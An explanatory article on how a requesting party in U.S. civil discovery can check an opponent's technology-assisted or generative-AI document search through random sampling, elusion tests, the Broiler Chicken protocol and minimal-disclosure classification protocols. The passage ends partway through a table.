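# Checking an adversary's AI-assisted search without seeing what it excluded

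## How one side searches its own files and what the other side sees

In the discovery stage of a U.S. civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents that bear on the dispute. The side that holds the files searches them itself and decides which ones match its opponent's request. When there are millions of emails, its lawyers often use a machine-learning model to sort them, which they call technology-assisted review (TAR) or predictive coding. The opponent sees only the documents that came through the search. The excluded documents are mostly irrelevant and often confidential, but they may include ones that would have won the opponent the case. Since 2012, when a federal court first approved the use of such a model, lawyers, judges and computer scientists have argued over how anyone could check such a search while most of the excluded files stay private.

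### The request and the duty to answer it

The requesting party asks for documents, and the producing party holds them, runs the search and hands over the results. The requesting party first sends a written request describing the categories of documents it wants. The federal rules, in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, give the producing party 30 days to answer. A document that falls within the request is called responsive, and the producing party must hand it over even if doing so damages its own case. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) notes that the constitutional right against self-incrimination is no excuse for withholding it, since that right applies only in criminal law. Discovery on this scale is found mostly in common-law countries. In Germany, a litigant can demand only documents that it can identify individually.

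Rule 26(b)(1) limits the duty to material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge weighs the burden of a search against what is at stake. The search need only be reasonable. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer signs each response, certifying after a reasonable inquiry that it complies with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. A judge must sanction a signer who breaks this rule without substantial justification.

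Judges have disagreed about whether the signature also certifies that nothing is missing. In the 2012 case that first approved TAR, five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination. The plaintiffs objected that a lawyer must certify a production as "complete" and "correct", and that using a model gave MSL's lawyers an excuse not to. Magistrate Judge Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, replied that those words apply only to initial disclosures, the witnesses and documents that a party volunteers because it means to use them itself. Peck added that with over three million emails, no lawyer using any search method could honestly certify completeness. But EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight* describes a later dispute in which a court read the same rule as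 requiring the lawyer to certify that a discovery response is "complete and correct". The wording of the rule favors Peck, but other provisions weigh against his reading. Rule 37 treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond, and Rule 26(e) obliges a party that learns of a material gap to fill it, though both depend on someone discovering the gap.

A producing party may also withhold responsive documents that are privileged, chiefly confidential communications between lawyer and client. A related protection covers work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepared for the litigation. This protection is strongest for the lawyers' mental impressions and theories. Rule 26(b)(5) requires the party to say when it withholds documents on either ground and to describe them well enough for its opponent to assess the claim. But this duty covers only information that is "otherwise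 discoverable", so the party does not list documents that its search classed as non-responsive.

### Where documents drop out

The parties start excluding documents long before any model runs, when they settle whose files to search (lawyers call these people custodians) and which systems, dates and file types to include. MSL agreed to thirty custodians, among them its president and most of its human resources staff. The plaintiffs also wanted the chief executive in France and seven male colleagues whose duties they meant to compare with their own, but Peck left all eight out of the first phase. The plaintiffs knew whom to ask for because they had worked at the company, but a requesting party without that history may not. Oard and Webber give examples of what this stage can miss: a message copied to someone whom nobody connected with the case, a file that survives only on a backup tape, or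 a document that a bad actor has disguised as a system file. They note that lawyers usually make these decisions with little formal evaluation of how much responsive material they will lose.

The producing party may next cull by keyword, keeping only documents that contain certain terms. Peck compared the way lawyers often choose those terms to the children's game Go Fish, in which one player guesses at cards that the other holds. The requesting party does not know what words the custodians used among themselves, and the producing party's own lawyers often do not know either. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, point out that culling limits every later step, because none of them can find a document that the cull removed. They call it illogical that so many reviews test only the steps after the cull. Using keywords to find training examples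 for a model does not have this problem, since it adds documents and removes none.

Then the model ranks or classifies what remains. MSL's software scored each email from 100 to zero. MSL proposed to review and produce only the top 40,000, at an estimated cost of $5 per document, or $200,000 in all. That would have left almost 99% of the emails unread. Peck refused to set a cutoff before anyone knew what was below it. Wherever the cutoff is set, the documents below it are excluded without anyone having looked at them.

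People usually read the documents above the line and label each one responsive or non-responsive. Documents can also drop out at this step, and that is hard to police. Grossman and Cormack report that if two competent reviewers each pick out 100 relevant documents from the same collection, they will typically have only about 67 in common. A responsive document may therefore be labeled non-responsive because of a fair difference of opinion, a tired reviewer or a wish to bury it, and in each case the other side doesn't receive it. The last step is the privilege check, which many lawyers still do by hand, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026).

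The requesting party receives the responsive documents, some data about them such as dates and senders, and a log of what the other side withheld as privileged. It gets anything more, such as the cutoff score or the examples that trained the model, only by agreement or court order.

### Three forms of review

In the oldest form of TAR, which the court considered in 2012, lawyers label a seed set of a few thousand documents, and the model learns from those labels to recognize responsive documents. Once its predictions stabilize, training stops and the model scores the whole collection. In some versions, the model selects part of its own training material, typically the documents for which its predictions are least certain. In either case, if the lawyers label every email about bonuses in the seed set non-responsive, the model will learn to leave them out.

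Continuous active learning has no separate training stage. The model selects the documents it rates most likely to be responsive, reviewers label them, and the model retrains on the new labels. This cycle repeats until responsive documents become scarce. One stopping rule, which Grossman and Cormack recommend, ends the review when the non-responsive labels outnumber the responsive ones by 1,000. Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, a dispute between two mining companies, correctly observed that the contents of the seed set matter much less under this method. The outcome depends more on the thousands of labels that reviewers supply during the review. A false "non-responsive" label hides one document, makes the model rank similar documents lower, and brings the review closer to stopping.

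Generative AI review replaces the examples with instructions. Lawyers write a prompt that explains what the case is about and what counts as responsive, and a language model judges each document against it. In one mode of a product from the software company Relativity, the model uses a single free-form prompt to rank every document from 0 to 4. The lawyers try the prompt on a small set of documents, look at the mistakes and revise it. Practitioners quoted by Relativity warn against tuning a prompt until it is perfect on a small sample, because it may then fail on the full collection.

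A prompt is short and in plain English, so an opponent who read it could spot an unduly narrow definition, which nobody could do from a list of numerical scores. Relativity's *Drawing Conclusions Negotiating AI in Your ESI Protocols* describes a hypothetical dispute over whether the opponent may read it. One side calls the prompt a lawyer's legal interpretation, and so protected work product, while the other likens it to search terms, which parties often exchange. Even a fair prompt would not settle much by itself, since the lawyers still decide which of the model's answers count as mistakes.

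It is not quite clear how far this newest form has spread. Arnold & Porter described TAR in general, including the newer AI tools, as commonplace for deciding responsiveness by April 2026. *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, a 2026 LegalTech News article by lawyers, predicted that generative AI would enter many document tasks that year but would not displace much traditional responsiveness review.

### Counting what a search missed

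Four terms recur in arguments about whether a search was good enough, and a small example helps define them. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, of which 100 are responsive. A model selects 200 documents and excludes the other 800.

| | Responsive | Non-responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put forward by the model | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Excluded by the model | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

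Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the search found, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of the documents the search put forward that are responsive, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The null set is the 800 excluded documents, which no person reviewed. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is responsive, here 20 of 800, or 2.5%.

A search can have an elusion rate of only 2.5% and still miss most of the responsive documents. Suppose the collection had held only 25 responsive documents and the model had found 5 of them. The null set would again contain 20 responsive documents among 800, for the same elusion rate of 2.5%, but recall would be 20%.

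Recall can also make a search look better than it was, depending on where the counting starts. Suppose a keyword cull had already removed another 60 responsive documents before the model ran, and reviewers then wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 that the model found. The requesting party would receive 72 of 160 responsive documents, or 45%, while the producing party could truthfully report that its model achieved 80% recall. Grossman and Cormack therefore want recall measured from end to end. In a real case, nobody knows the true figures without reading the null set, so the parties rely on estimates from a random sample, with a margin of error.

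### What each side stands to gain

The producing party usually wants to produce as little as necessary and keep the search cheap (Roitblat, 2020, *FOMO*), while the requesting party wants the search to be as complete as possible. At MSL's rate of $5 per document, reading all three million emails would have cost about $15 million. A party can save money by searching fewer custodians' files, setting a higher cutoff, or stopping earlier, and it can hide damaging documents in the same ways. A search designed to save money can therefore look identical from the outside to one designed to hide documents.

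Roitblat argues that stopping early does less harm than requesting parties fear, because lawyers need the information in documents, and the same fact tends to appear in many of them. If a search has found 100,000 responsive documents at 80% recall, 25,000 remain unfound. A topic that appears in none of the 100,000 is probably very rare, occurring in at most about one responsive document in 33,000. By Roitblat's figures, the missed documents would contain a topic absent from the found ones in at most about 2.6% of cases. In a supporting test on 1,676 short messages, a search with 81% recall found all 100 topics in the set.

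This should reassure an opponent who worries about accidental omissions, but not one who suspects deliberate ones. The calculation assumes that documents are missed regardless of their subject, and the test used labels that nobody had a motive to falsify. A producing party that wants to hide one topic can label every document on it non-responsive, and the missed documents will then be exactly the ones that contain new information.

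Requesting parties may also be tempted to abuse the process. A broad request costs little to write and a lot to answer. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign requests too, certifying that they are not meant to harass, delay or needlessly run up costs. Demands for openness about the search can be misused in the same way. In the MSL case, the plaintiffs proposed their own keywords, and MSL then had to review and label another 4,000 documents. Nothing suggests the plaintiffs acted in bad faith, but a party that only wanted to raise its opponent's costs, and with them the price of a settlement, could have made the same request.

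Some litigants also can't afford the expert help they need to ask sensible questions about a search. *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice* (Endo, 2018) gives the example of an employee who sues a multinational company for discrimination. Three supervisors who each generate a hundred emails a day produce more than 100,000 documents in a year, so the company has a fair case for using a model to search them. The employee must then either pay for an expert, which could cost more than the claim is worth, or trust a process whose results come without reasons. Endo notes that most of the early court decisions involved sophisticated litigants who could afford experts.

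The producing party, which has a motive to produce too little, thus runs the model and supplies the labels, and those labels are also used to calculate the figures that are supposed to expose a bad search. In the 1,000-document example, if the producing party rereads the null set and labels 15 of the 20 missed documents non-responsive, its measured recall rises from 80% to 94%, though it has not handed over any more documents. The requesting party could catch this by reading the null set itself, but it has no right to see most of the documents it would need to check, which include its opponent's legal advice, trade secrets and unrelated staff correspondence. The rules let a party claw back a privileged document that it handed over by mistake, but Oard and Webber cite research on hindsight bias which suggests that lawyers who have seen such a document may be unable to think about the case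 as they did before.

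## What a random sample of the excluded documents can prove

Random sampling is the usual way to check a search without disclosing every document it excluded. After the search, the producing party draws a few thousand documents at random, has someone label them again, and uses the results to estimate how many responsive documents the search missed. The requesting party sees only some figures and a few dozen documents.

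Some of the sample has to come from the excluded documents. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on the selected documents alone cannot put any useful limit on what is missing, so a producing party cannot rely on the size and quality of its production to show that little is missing. Two collections can have identical selected documents and labels, even if none of the excluded documents are responsive in one collection and all of them are in the other. Someone who sees only the selected documents cannot tell the two collections apart, so the only limit they can put on the number of missing responsive documents is the total number of excluded documents.

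### The protocol in *Broiler Chicken*

Later litigants have borrowed a sampling protocol from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case over the price of chicken. Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018) ordered the protocol together with Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the work on keyword culling described above and was serving as special master, a neutral expert who helps a judge manage a case.

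The protocol starts once the producing party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents. The party divides its collection into three piles: documents the review identified as responsive, documents a person read and labeled non-responsive, and the null set. It draws 500 documents at random from the first pile, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third. If the party used no model, there is no null set, and it draws 2,500 from the second pile instead of 500.

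The party then mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of which pile each one came from or how anyone labeled it before. An expert, a lawyer who knows the case and the requests, labels them all afresh. The producing party chooses this expert, who may have worked on the original review. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue that the labeling has to be blind because otherwise nobody can say how far off the resulting estimate might be. They compare reviewers who know the earlier labels to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer.

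The producing party then lists the 3,000 documents in a table with each one's identification number, the pile it came from, and the expert's decisions on responsiveness and privilege. The requesting party and the special master receive this table and an estimate of recall. They also receive a copy of every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the producing party had not already identified for production. So the requesting party learns how the expert labeled all 3,000 documents, but it cannot read the excluded ones that the expert called non-responsive.

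The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the excluded documents still seem to include many responsive ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party continues the review and repeats the validation as needed. The special master settles any disagreement.

### A worked example

Suppose a collection of one million documents, with nothing privileged in it, gives these results:

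| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 60,000 | 500 | 450 | 54,000 |
| Rejected by people | 90,000 | 500 | 25 | 4,500 |
| Null set | 850,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 8,500 |

Each estimate in the last column is the size of the pile multiplied by the share of its sample that was responsive. The search found about 54,000 of about 67,000 responsive documents, so estimated recall is 80.6%.

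Under the order, a recall of roughly 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but adequacy also depends on how important the missed documents are and whether they contain anything new. Honest experts disagree about many documents, which lowers measured recall. According to Grossman and Cormack, if one expert read an entire collection and a second expert independently checked the work, measured recall would be only about 65%. A figure far above 80% is therefore a reason to ask who labeled the documents and what they knew.

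The estimate also depends on luck. Another random draw from the same null set might easily have contained 14 responsive documents, or 27. Finding 20 in 2,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.5% for the elusion rate, which means between 5,200 and 13,100 missed documents in the null set. Recall could then be anywhere from about 75% to 85%, before allowing for luck in the other two samples, which widens the range slightly. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, distinguishes such exact intervals from approximate ones, which may reach 95% only on average.)

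A sample of three thousand documents is a lot for a lawyer to read, and it still can't show whether a search was fairly good or very good. Grossman and Cormack conclude that samples of this size can expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

### Sampling only the null set

Many producing parties skip the first two piles and sample only the null set, a check called an elusion test. In the example, ignoring the 4,500 responsive documents that people had wrongly rejected would raise estimated recall from 80.6% to 86.4%. The usual calculation also treats every produced document as truly responsive, which would raise the estimate further, to 87.6%.

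The distortion is mild here because the reviewers made few mistakes. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, gives a more severe hypothetical in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. In it, reviewers have read one million of five million documents and wrongly rejected 300,000 responsive ones. The elusion test gives a recall of 76%, while sampling all three piles gives 37%.

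Forrest chose those numbers to make the point, but real reviews have produced gaps nearly as large. ACEDS reports a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman and three colleagues on 169,000 documents from a real case. In five instances, the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In one of these, it gave an estimate of 91%, compared with 55% from the fuller sample. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion test found no responsive documents in the null set, which gave an estimate of 100% recall. When an expert blindly labeled a random sample of the whole collection, the estimate was 64%. The model had selected the missing documents for review, but contract reviewers had rejected them.

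A party can easily hide a document from an elusion test by having a reviewer label it non-responsive, which removes it from the null set that the test samples. In 2025, a magistrate judge in a case over insulin prices rejected a defendant's elusion-only plan and ordered the *Broiler Chicken* protocol instead.

### When responsive documents are rare

Lawyers often choose a sample size from a stock formula, and two common results are 385 and about 2,400 documents. At 95% confidence, the first gives a margin of error of five percentage points and the second gives two. Neither margin applies to recall. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces what it calls an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 to a calculation about elusion.

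The precision of a recall estimate depends on how many responsive documents the sample contains, so a random sample has to be larger when few documents are responsive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the familiar sample size of 385 has to count only responsive documents. If 2% of a collection is responsive, a random sample of 385 documents would include about eight responsive ones, and it would take a sample of about 19,000 to include 385.

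In one example, a collection has 500,000 documents, of which an earlier sample suggested that 10,000 were responsive. The review selects 8,500. The party then labels 1,500 of the remaining documents and finds 10 responsive ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. Although low, that rate implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%. The true interval is wider because the figure of 10,000 was also an estimate.

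Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the software vendor Relativity, want parties to explain such a range as a feature of the collection, not a fault in the method. They are right about the statistics, but a requesting party given a range of 41% to 83% still doesn't know whether its opponent found most of the documents or fewer than half.

### Testing until a sample passes

A party whose search fails validation will usually review more documents and test again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a common form of this practice. The party samples the excluded documents and stops if it finds nothing responsive. Otherwise, it uses the sample to train the model further, continues the review, and later draws another sample. Each new test is another chance to pass by luck. If 1% of the excluded documents are responsive, a sample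 of 300 will contain none of them about 5% of the time. A party that drew ten such samples would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once, even if the search never improved.

The same bias arises when reviewers keep checking a single sample and stop as soon as it shows the recall they want. Lewis and colleagues demonstrate this with a collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is 50% recall. If the sample has ten documents and reviewers stop when they find the fifth, true recall averages only about 45%.

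All this can happen even when the party is honest. A dishonest party could also draw several samples in private and report the most favorable one. The *Broiler Chicken* order requires a random sample, but it does not specify who draws it or how anyone else could confirm that the reported sample was the first one drawn.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's statistical remedy is for the party to fix both the search and the test before anyone looks at the validation labels. If the search fails the test, the party can use those labels to improve it, but must then retest it on a fresh sample or follow a plan, made in advance, that allows for repeated testing.

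Lewis and colleagues offer a rule of the second kind for continuous active learning. Before the review, the party labels random documents until it has, for example, 30 responsive ones. The review then runs until it has found 28 of those 30. If true recall were only 80%, the review would find at least 28 about 4% of the time, so stopping there gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. The required number depends on the sample size. A sample of 14 responsive documents requires finding all 14, a sample of 158 requires 135, and a sample of 457 requires 380. Building the sample can take a lot of labeling. In one category they tested, about one document in 410 was responsive, so finding 30 responsive documents would mean labeling more than 12,000.

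A larger sample can also help a reluctant party produce fewer documents. With a sample of 14 documents, the review must find every one and will usually overshoot the 80% target by a wide margin. With 457, it can stop much closer to the target. The paper observes that a litigant who would prefer to produce nothing does not want its lawyers to deliver 90% when only 80% is required.

The guarantee depends on the sample's labels being correct and on the review treating those documents like any others. A producing party that knew which 30 documents were in the sample could make sure its review found 28 of them.

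### If the labels are dishonest

Every figure so far depends on the expert's labels being correct. Blinding protects against an expert swayed by an earlier label. It is much weaker against one who wants a particular result, because it hides which pile a document came from but not its contents. A lawyer who knows the case will recognize an email that could lose it. One who also worked on the original review may remember which documents went to the other side.

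False labels then inflate estimated recall, as they did in the earlier 1,000-document example. If the expert here labels half of the missed documents in the sample "non-responsive", the estimated number of misses falls from 13,000 to 6,500, and estimated recall rises from 80.6% to 89.3%. The requesting party receives a table in which almost 2,500 excluded documents are labeled "non-responsive", and it cannot check any of them.

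A narrow definition of "responsive" is harder still to detect. Suppose the request covers all communications about prices, but the producing party reads it as covering only communications with competitors. If the model, the reviewers and the expert all apply that reading, all three estimates halve. Under that reading, the search found 27,000 responsive documents and missed 6,500, so its recall is 27,000 / 33,500, again 80.6%. By the original definition, the requesting party has received only 27,000 of 67,000 responsive documents, or about 40%.

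If only the expert had used the narrow reading, the requesting party might have noticed. It already holds the 500 documents sampled from the produced pile, and more than half of them would be marked non-responsive in the table. When the whole review uses that reading from the start, the labels are consistent and nothing in the table looks odd.

A bigger sample fixes neither problem. If the expert who overlooks half of the missed relevant documents labeled 20,000 documents from the null set instead of 2,000, the interval for recall would shrink to roughly 88% to 90%. The estimate would look far more reliable, but the interval would exclude the true recall of 80.6%.

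Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari have a correction for imperfect labels. If the labeler is sure to label correctly at least half of the responsive documents of every kind, doubling the upper limit on the number of misses keeps it valid. This works for a tired or inexperienced labeler whose error rate someone has measured. But an expert who is hiding one topic labels none of the documents on it as responsive, so no multiplier can correct the limit to account for them.

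The sample also cannot include documents that never entered the collection. Gilbert defined the collection as what remained after keywords and other culling, and the protocol assumes that someone has already established that it is adequate. If the keywords had kept 70% of the responsive documents, overall recall in the example would be about 56%, not 80.6%. Grossman and Cormack call it sleight of hand to report the model's figure alone, yet the protocol that Grossman signed also measures recall only among the documents left after the cull. Other parts of the order partly address this problem. The requesting party could propose a limited number of custodians whose email would skip the keyword cull, and a party that used any culling method beyond the agreed ones had to disclose it.

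### What an independent reader would find

Now suppose that someone whom the producing party doesn't control reads a random sample of the null set and labels it correctly. A sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly excluded document if 1% of the null set were responsive. If only 0.1% were responsive, the chance would fall to 26%. For the null set of 850,000 documents in the example, the figures are:

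| Wrongly excluded documents | Chance that 300 reveal one | Chance that 2,000 reveal one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 (1%) | 95% | almost 100% | 300 |
| 850 (0.1%) | 26% | 86% | 3,000 |
| 85 (0.01%) | 3% | 18% | 29,000 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 2% | 220,000 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 807,500 |

An independent reader who samples the excluded documents would quickly discover that a search had dropped thousands of responsive ones, but would almost certainly miss ten that a party had hidden. To be 95% sure of catching a single hidden document, the reader would have to review 95% of the excluded documents, which would then no longer be private in any useful sense.

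A cleverer sampling plan would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid test able to rule out m missed documents in a null set of N requires reading, on average, close to N/m documents, even if the tester chooses each document based on the previous ones. At the usual 95% levels, the best possible plan would still need about a third as many documents as simple random sampling.

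A sample with no relevant documents doesn't prove that the search excluded none. In one example, a search excludes 70,000 documents, and a random sample of 300 of them contains nothing relevant. At 97.5% confidence, the excluded set could still contain as many as 853 relevant documents. One relevant document in the sample would raise that limit to 1,287, and two would raise it to 1,668.

A requesting party can learn much more from a small sample if it has a specific suspicion about where documents are hidden. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that a tester may divide the null set into groups, such as by date or type of document, and sample some more heavily than others without losing the statistical guarantee. Suppose a company has hidden 50 emails, all from one executive's mailbox, which accounts for 10,000 documents in the null set. A sample of 300 spread over all 850,000 documents would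 have less than a 2% chance of including any of the 50, while a sample of 300 from that mailbox would have a 78% chance.

### Whether the missed documents would add anything

A producing party might accept all of this and still argue, as Roitblat does, that missed documents rarely contain anything new. A topic that occurs in one responsive document in 33,000 has a 5% chance of being absent from the 100,000 documents found and a 53% chance of appearing among the 25,000 missed. Multiplying the two gives the 2.6% reported above. In *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, Roitblat (2022) repeats the calculation for weaker searches and gets 3.6% at 70% recall, 4.3% at 60% and 4.75% at 50%. Roitblat concludes that even a search that finds half of the responsive documents will probably miss no significant information.

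This conclusion is too strong, even for honest searches. The first number in the multiplication is always 5%, because Roitblat chose a 95% confidence level, so the answer could never exceed 5% however bad the search was. The calculation also covers only topics of one particular rarity. If a fact appears in one document, a search with 80% recall that misses documents at random has a 20% chance of missing the fact. The chance falls to 4% if the fact appears in two documents and to 0.8% if it appears in three. Roitblat's reassurance therefore holds for subjects that people discussed repeatedly, but not for a fact that appears in only one email, such as an admission of what happened.

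Roitblat's larger test has the same limitation. It used almost 12 million web pages that a commercial system had sorted into 64 topics. Roitblat shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many a reader would have to read to see every topic at least once. In 95% of the shuffles, 18.4% of the pages were enough. But even the rarest topic appeared on about 17 pages, so the test could not show what happens to a fact recorded only once.

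The assumption that misses are unrelated to what the documents say can be wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. Roitblat mentions a bribery case in which employees wrote "chocolates" when they meant bribes. Until a reviewer works that out, every email about chocolates looks irrelevant, and the search may miss all of them. Roitblat's analysis excludes such cases because it covers only documents that an imperfect search failed to reach. Roitblat also repeated the short-message test with continuous active learning, which does not select documents at random, and again found every topic, but this test also used correct labels.

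An adversary can make the assumption fail on purpose. Suppose that 50 of the 67,000 responsive documents in the worked example concern a secret agreement. A search that missed documents at random would almost certainly find some of them, but the producing party has its reviewers label all 50 non-responsive. Recall then falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no sample could detect. The 500 documents drawn from the rejected pile have about a 24% chance of including at least one of the 50, and the producing party's own expert labels any that appear.

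## Protocols and penalties that make honest labels the best choice

A sample is weak evidence when the party under suspicion labels it. One remedy is to make that party lose more than it gains by labeling falsely. Computer scientists have designed procedures in which a producing party that mislabels its documents reveals more of its private files. Game theorists have worked out how often an inspector must check, and how heavy the penalty must be, to remove the incentive to cheat.

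Both approaches start from a conflict of interest in discovery. Gelbach and Kobayashi (2016), in *The Law and Economics of Proportionality in Discovery*, point out that the producing party's lawyer has to "act as his adversary's agent", since deciding whether a document is responsive often means deciding whether it helps the other side. Any vagueness in the request gives the lawyer discretion. Gelbach and Kobayashi call the resulting loss a cross-party agency cost, from the economic term for what people lose when someone with different interests works on their behalf. The requesting party also cannot dismiss its opponent's lawyer, as a client could dismiss a lazy lawyer of its own.

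### The critical points protocol

*Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) presents a procedure that removes this discretion under some strong assumptions. It adds a neutral third party that both sides trust to hold all the documents and run agreed calculations on them. A court could provide the third party, or the company that hosts the producing party's email could take the role.

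Software first turns each document into a point in a space with many dimensions. The protocol assumes that some flat boundary has every responsive document on one side and every non-responsive document on the other. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line. In one dimension, it is a cutoff score. The procedure then has five steps:

1. The producing party gives the neutral party every document and marks the ones it considers responsive.
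2. If no flat boundary separates the marked documents from the unmarked ones, the neutral party sends everything to the requesting party and the procedure ends.
3. Otherwise, the neutral party looks for critical points. An unmarked document is critical if some flat boundary would still fit all the labels after that one document's label changed to "responsive".
4. The requesting party receives the marked documents and the critical points, and labels them itself. A court settles any disagreement.
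5. The neutral party takes the labels that came out of step 4, applies a calculation called the leak operator, and sends the requesting party every document that the operator returns.

The leak operator finds the documents that could still be responsive given the confirmed labels. Many flat boundaries may separate the set A+ of documents confirmed as responsive from the set A− of documents confirmed as non-responsive. Leak(A+, A−) contains every document that at least one of these boundaries puts on the responsive side, together with A− itself.

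Suppose ten documents have scores from 1 to 10, and documents 8, 9 and 10 are responsive. An honest producing party marks those three. Document 7 is critical because a cutoff between 6 and 7 would fit the labels if 7 were responsive too. Document 6 is not critical, because no single cutoff could make 6 responsive and 7 non-responsive. The requesting party therefore reads documents 7 to 10 and agrees with the labels. Every cutoff that fits those labels lies between 7 and 8, so the producing party reveals only one non-responsive document.

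Now suppose it tries to hide document 8 by marking only 9 and 10. Document 8 becomes the critical point, so the requesting party reads it and objects, and the court agrees. The confirmed labels now cover three responsive documents and no non-responsive ones. Even a cutoff below 1 fits them, so all ten documents leak. Other false reports do no better:

| Documents marked responsive | Documents the requesting party sees |
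|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 (the truth) | 7 to 10 |
| 9, 10 | All ten |
| 10 | All ten |
| 8, 9 | All ten, since no cutoff fits |
| None | All ten |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 to 10 |

The paper proves that the protocol is correct, minimal and truthful in any number of dimensions, as long as a flat boundary fits the true labels. Correct means that the requesting party receives every responsive document whatever its opponent reports. Minimal means that an honest report reveals as few non-responsive documents as possible. Truthful means that no false report reveals fewer documents than an honest one. A false report leaves the two sides with fewer confirmed labels near the true boundary, so more boundaries fit those labels and the protocol reveals more documents.

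Any correct protocol must reveal the critical points. Suppose a protocol kept document 7 private, and the producing party marked only 8, 9 and 10 as responsive. The neutral party cannot judge relevance and the requesting party never reads document 7, so the protocol would end the same way whether or not document 7 was responsive. If it was, a responsive document would be missing. The same argument applies to every critical point, since each could be responsive without violating the assumption about the boundary.

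For a large collection, the parties would run the protocol on a sample. The requesting party would train a classifier on the documents it saw, and the neutral party would apply it to the rest of the collection and hand over the documents the classifier selected. The requesting party would have seen only some of the non-responsive documents in the sample, but if it used a support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest margin, it would get exactly the same classifier as if it had trained on the whole sample.

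### When no clean boundary exists

If the assumption about the boundary is wrong, the incentives reverse, and the producing party can do better by hiding a responsive document. Suppose document 3 is also responsive, perhaps because it is one of the emails in which "chocolates" means bribes. An honest producing party marks 3, 8, 9 and 10. No cutoff fits those labels, so it must reveal everything. If it leaves out document 3, the requesting party reads documents 7 to 10, agrees with every label and never learns that document 3 exists. This could happen in practice because a damaging email may well not resemble the ordinary responsive ones.

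A more flexible boundary might fit such a collection. The 2022 paper extends its theorems to kernel methods, which allow curved boundaries. But a more flexible boundary also makes more documents critical, because it allows more combinations of labels. With a Gaussian kernel, a popular kind the paper mentions, every possible labeling of distinct documents has a boundary that fits it. Every non-responsive document is then critical, and the minimal disclosure is the whole collection.

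Flat boundaries have the same problem when the space has more dimensions than there are documents. Text often has hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so a flat boundary could probably fit almost any labeling of a sample of a few thousand documents. The protocol therefore needs a simple boundary to protect privacy, and that boundary must also be accurate for the protocol to catch hidden documents.

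### A version that tolerates errors

*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that a boundary fit every label. Its protocol works within continuous active learning. In each round, the neutral party takes the documents that the current model scores highest (1,000 in the paper's experiments), and the producing party labels them. The requesting party then checks some of those labels before the model retrains.

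In the stricter of two versions, the neutral party finds the cutoff score that best fits the producing party's labels. It sends the requesting party every document that scores above the cutoff or is marked responsive. Working down from the cutoff, it then sends the i-th remaining document with probability c/i, or with certainty if c/i is more than 1. If the requesting party finds a responsive document that the producing party labeled non-responsive, and the court agrees, the requesting party gets to read the whole batch.

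The constant is c = (2 + 2e/k) × ln(1/δ), where e is the number of reported labels that the best cutoff gets wrong, k is a tolerance of at least 1, and δ is the accepted chance that the check fails. With e = 0, k = 1 and δ = 1%, c is about 9.2. The requesting party then reads the first nine documents below the cutoff, and has a 9% chance of reading the hundredth and a 1% chance of reading the nine-hundredth. On average, it reads about six documents between the 10th and 20th places, six between the 20th and 40th, and six more each time the distance doubles.

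This pattern keeps disclosure low, because the number of documents read grows only with the logarithm of the batch size. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better, because matching the best cutoff's recall on every possible batch requires revealing at least one document from each of these doubling ranges. Otherwise, there would be no way to determine where the responsive documents end.

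The guarantees depend on how untidy the batch is. Let e* be the smallest number of documents that any cutoff would misclassify if all labels were true. With probability at least 1 − δ, recall within the batch is at least 1 − (e* + k − 1)/N+, where N+ is the number of responsive documents. This holds even if the producing party lies. If it is honest, the expected number of non-responsive documents revealed is at most (2 + 2e*/k) × ln(N−) × ln(1/δ) + e*, where N− is the number of non-responsive documents. For a batch of 1,000 documents, 50 of them responsive, with k = 1 and δ = 1%, the limits are:

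| Documents the best cutoff misclassifies | Guaranteed recall | Most non-responsive documents revealed, on average |
|---|---|---|
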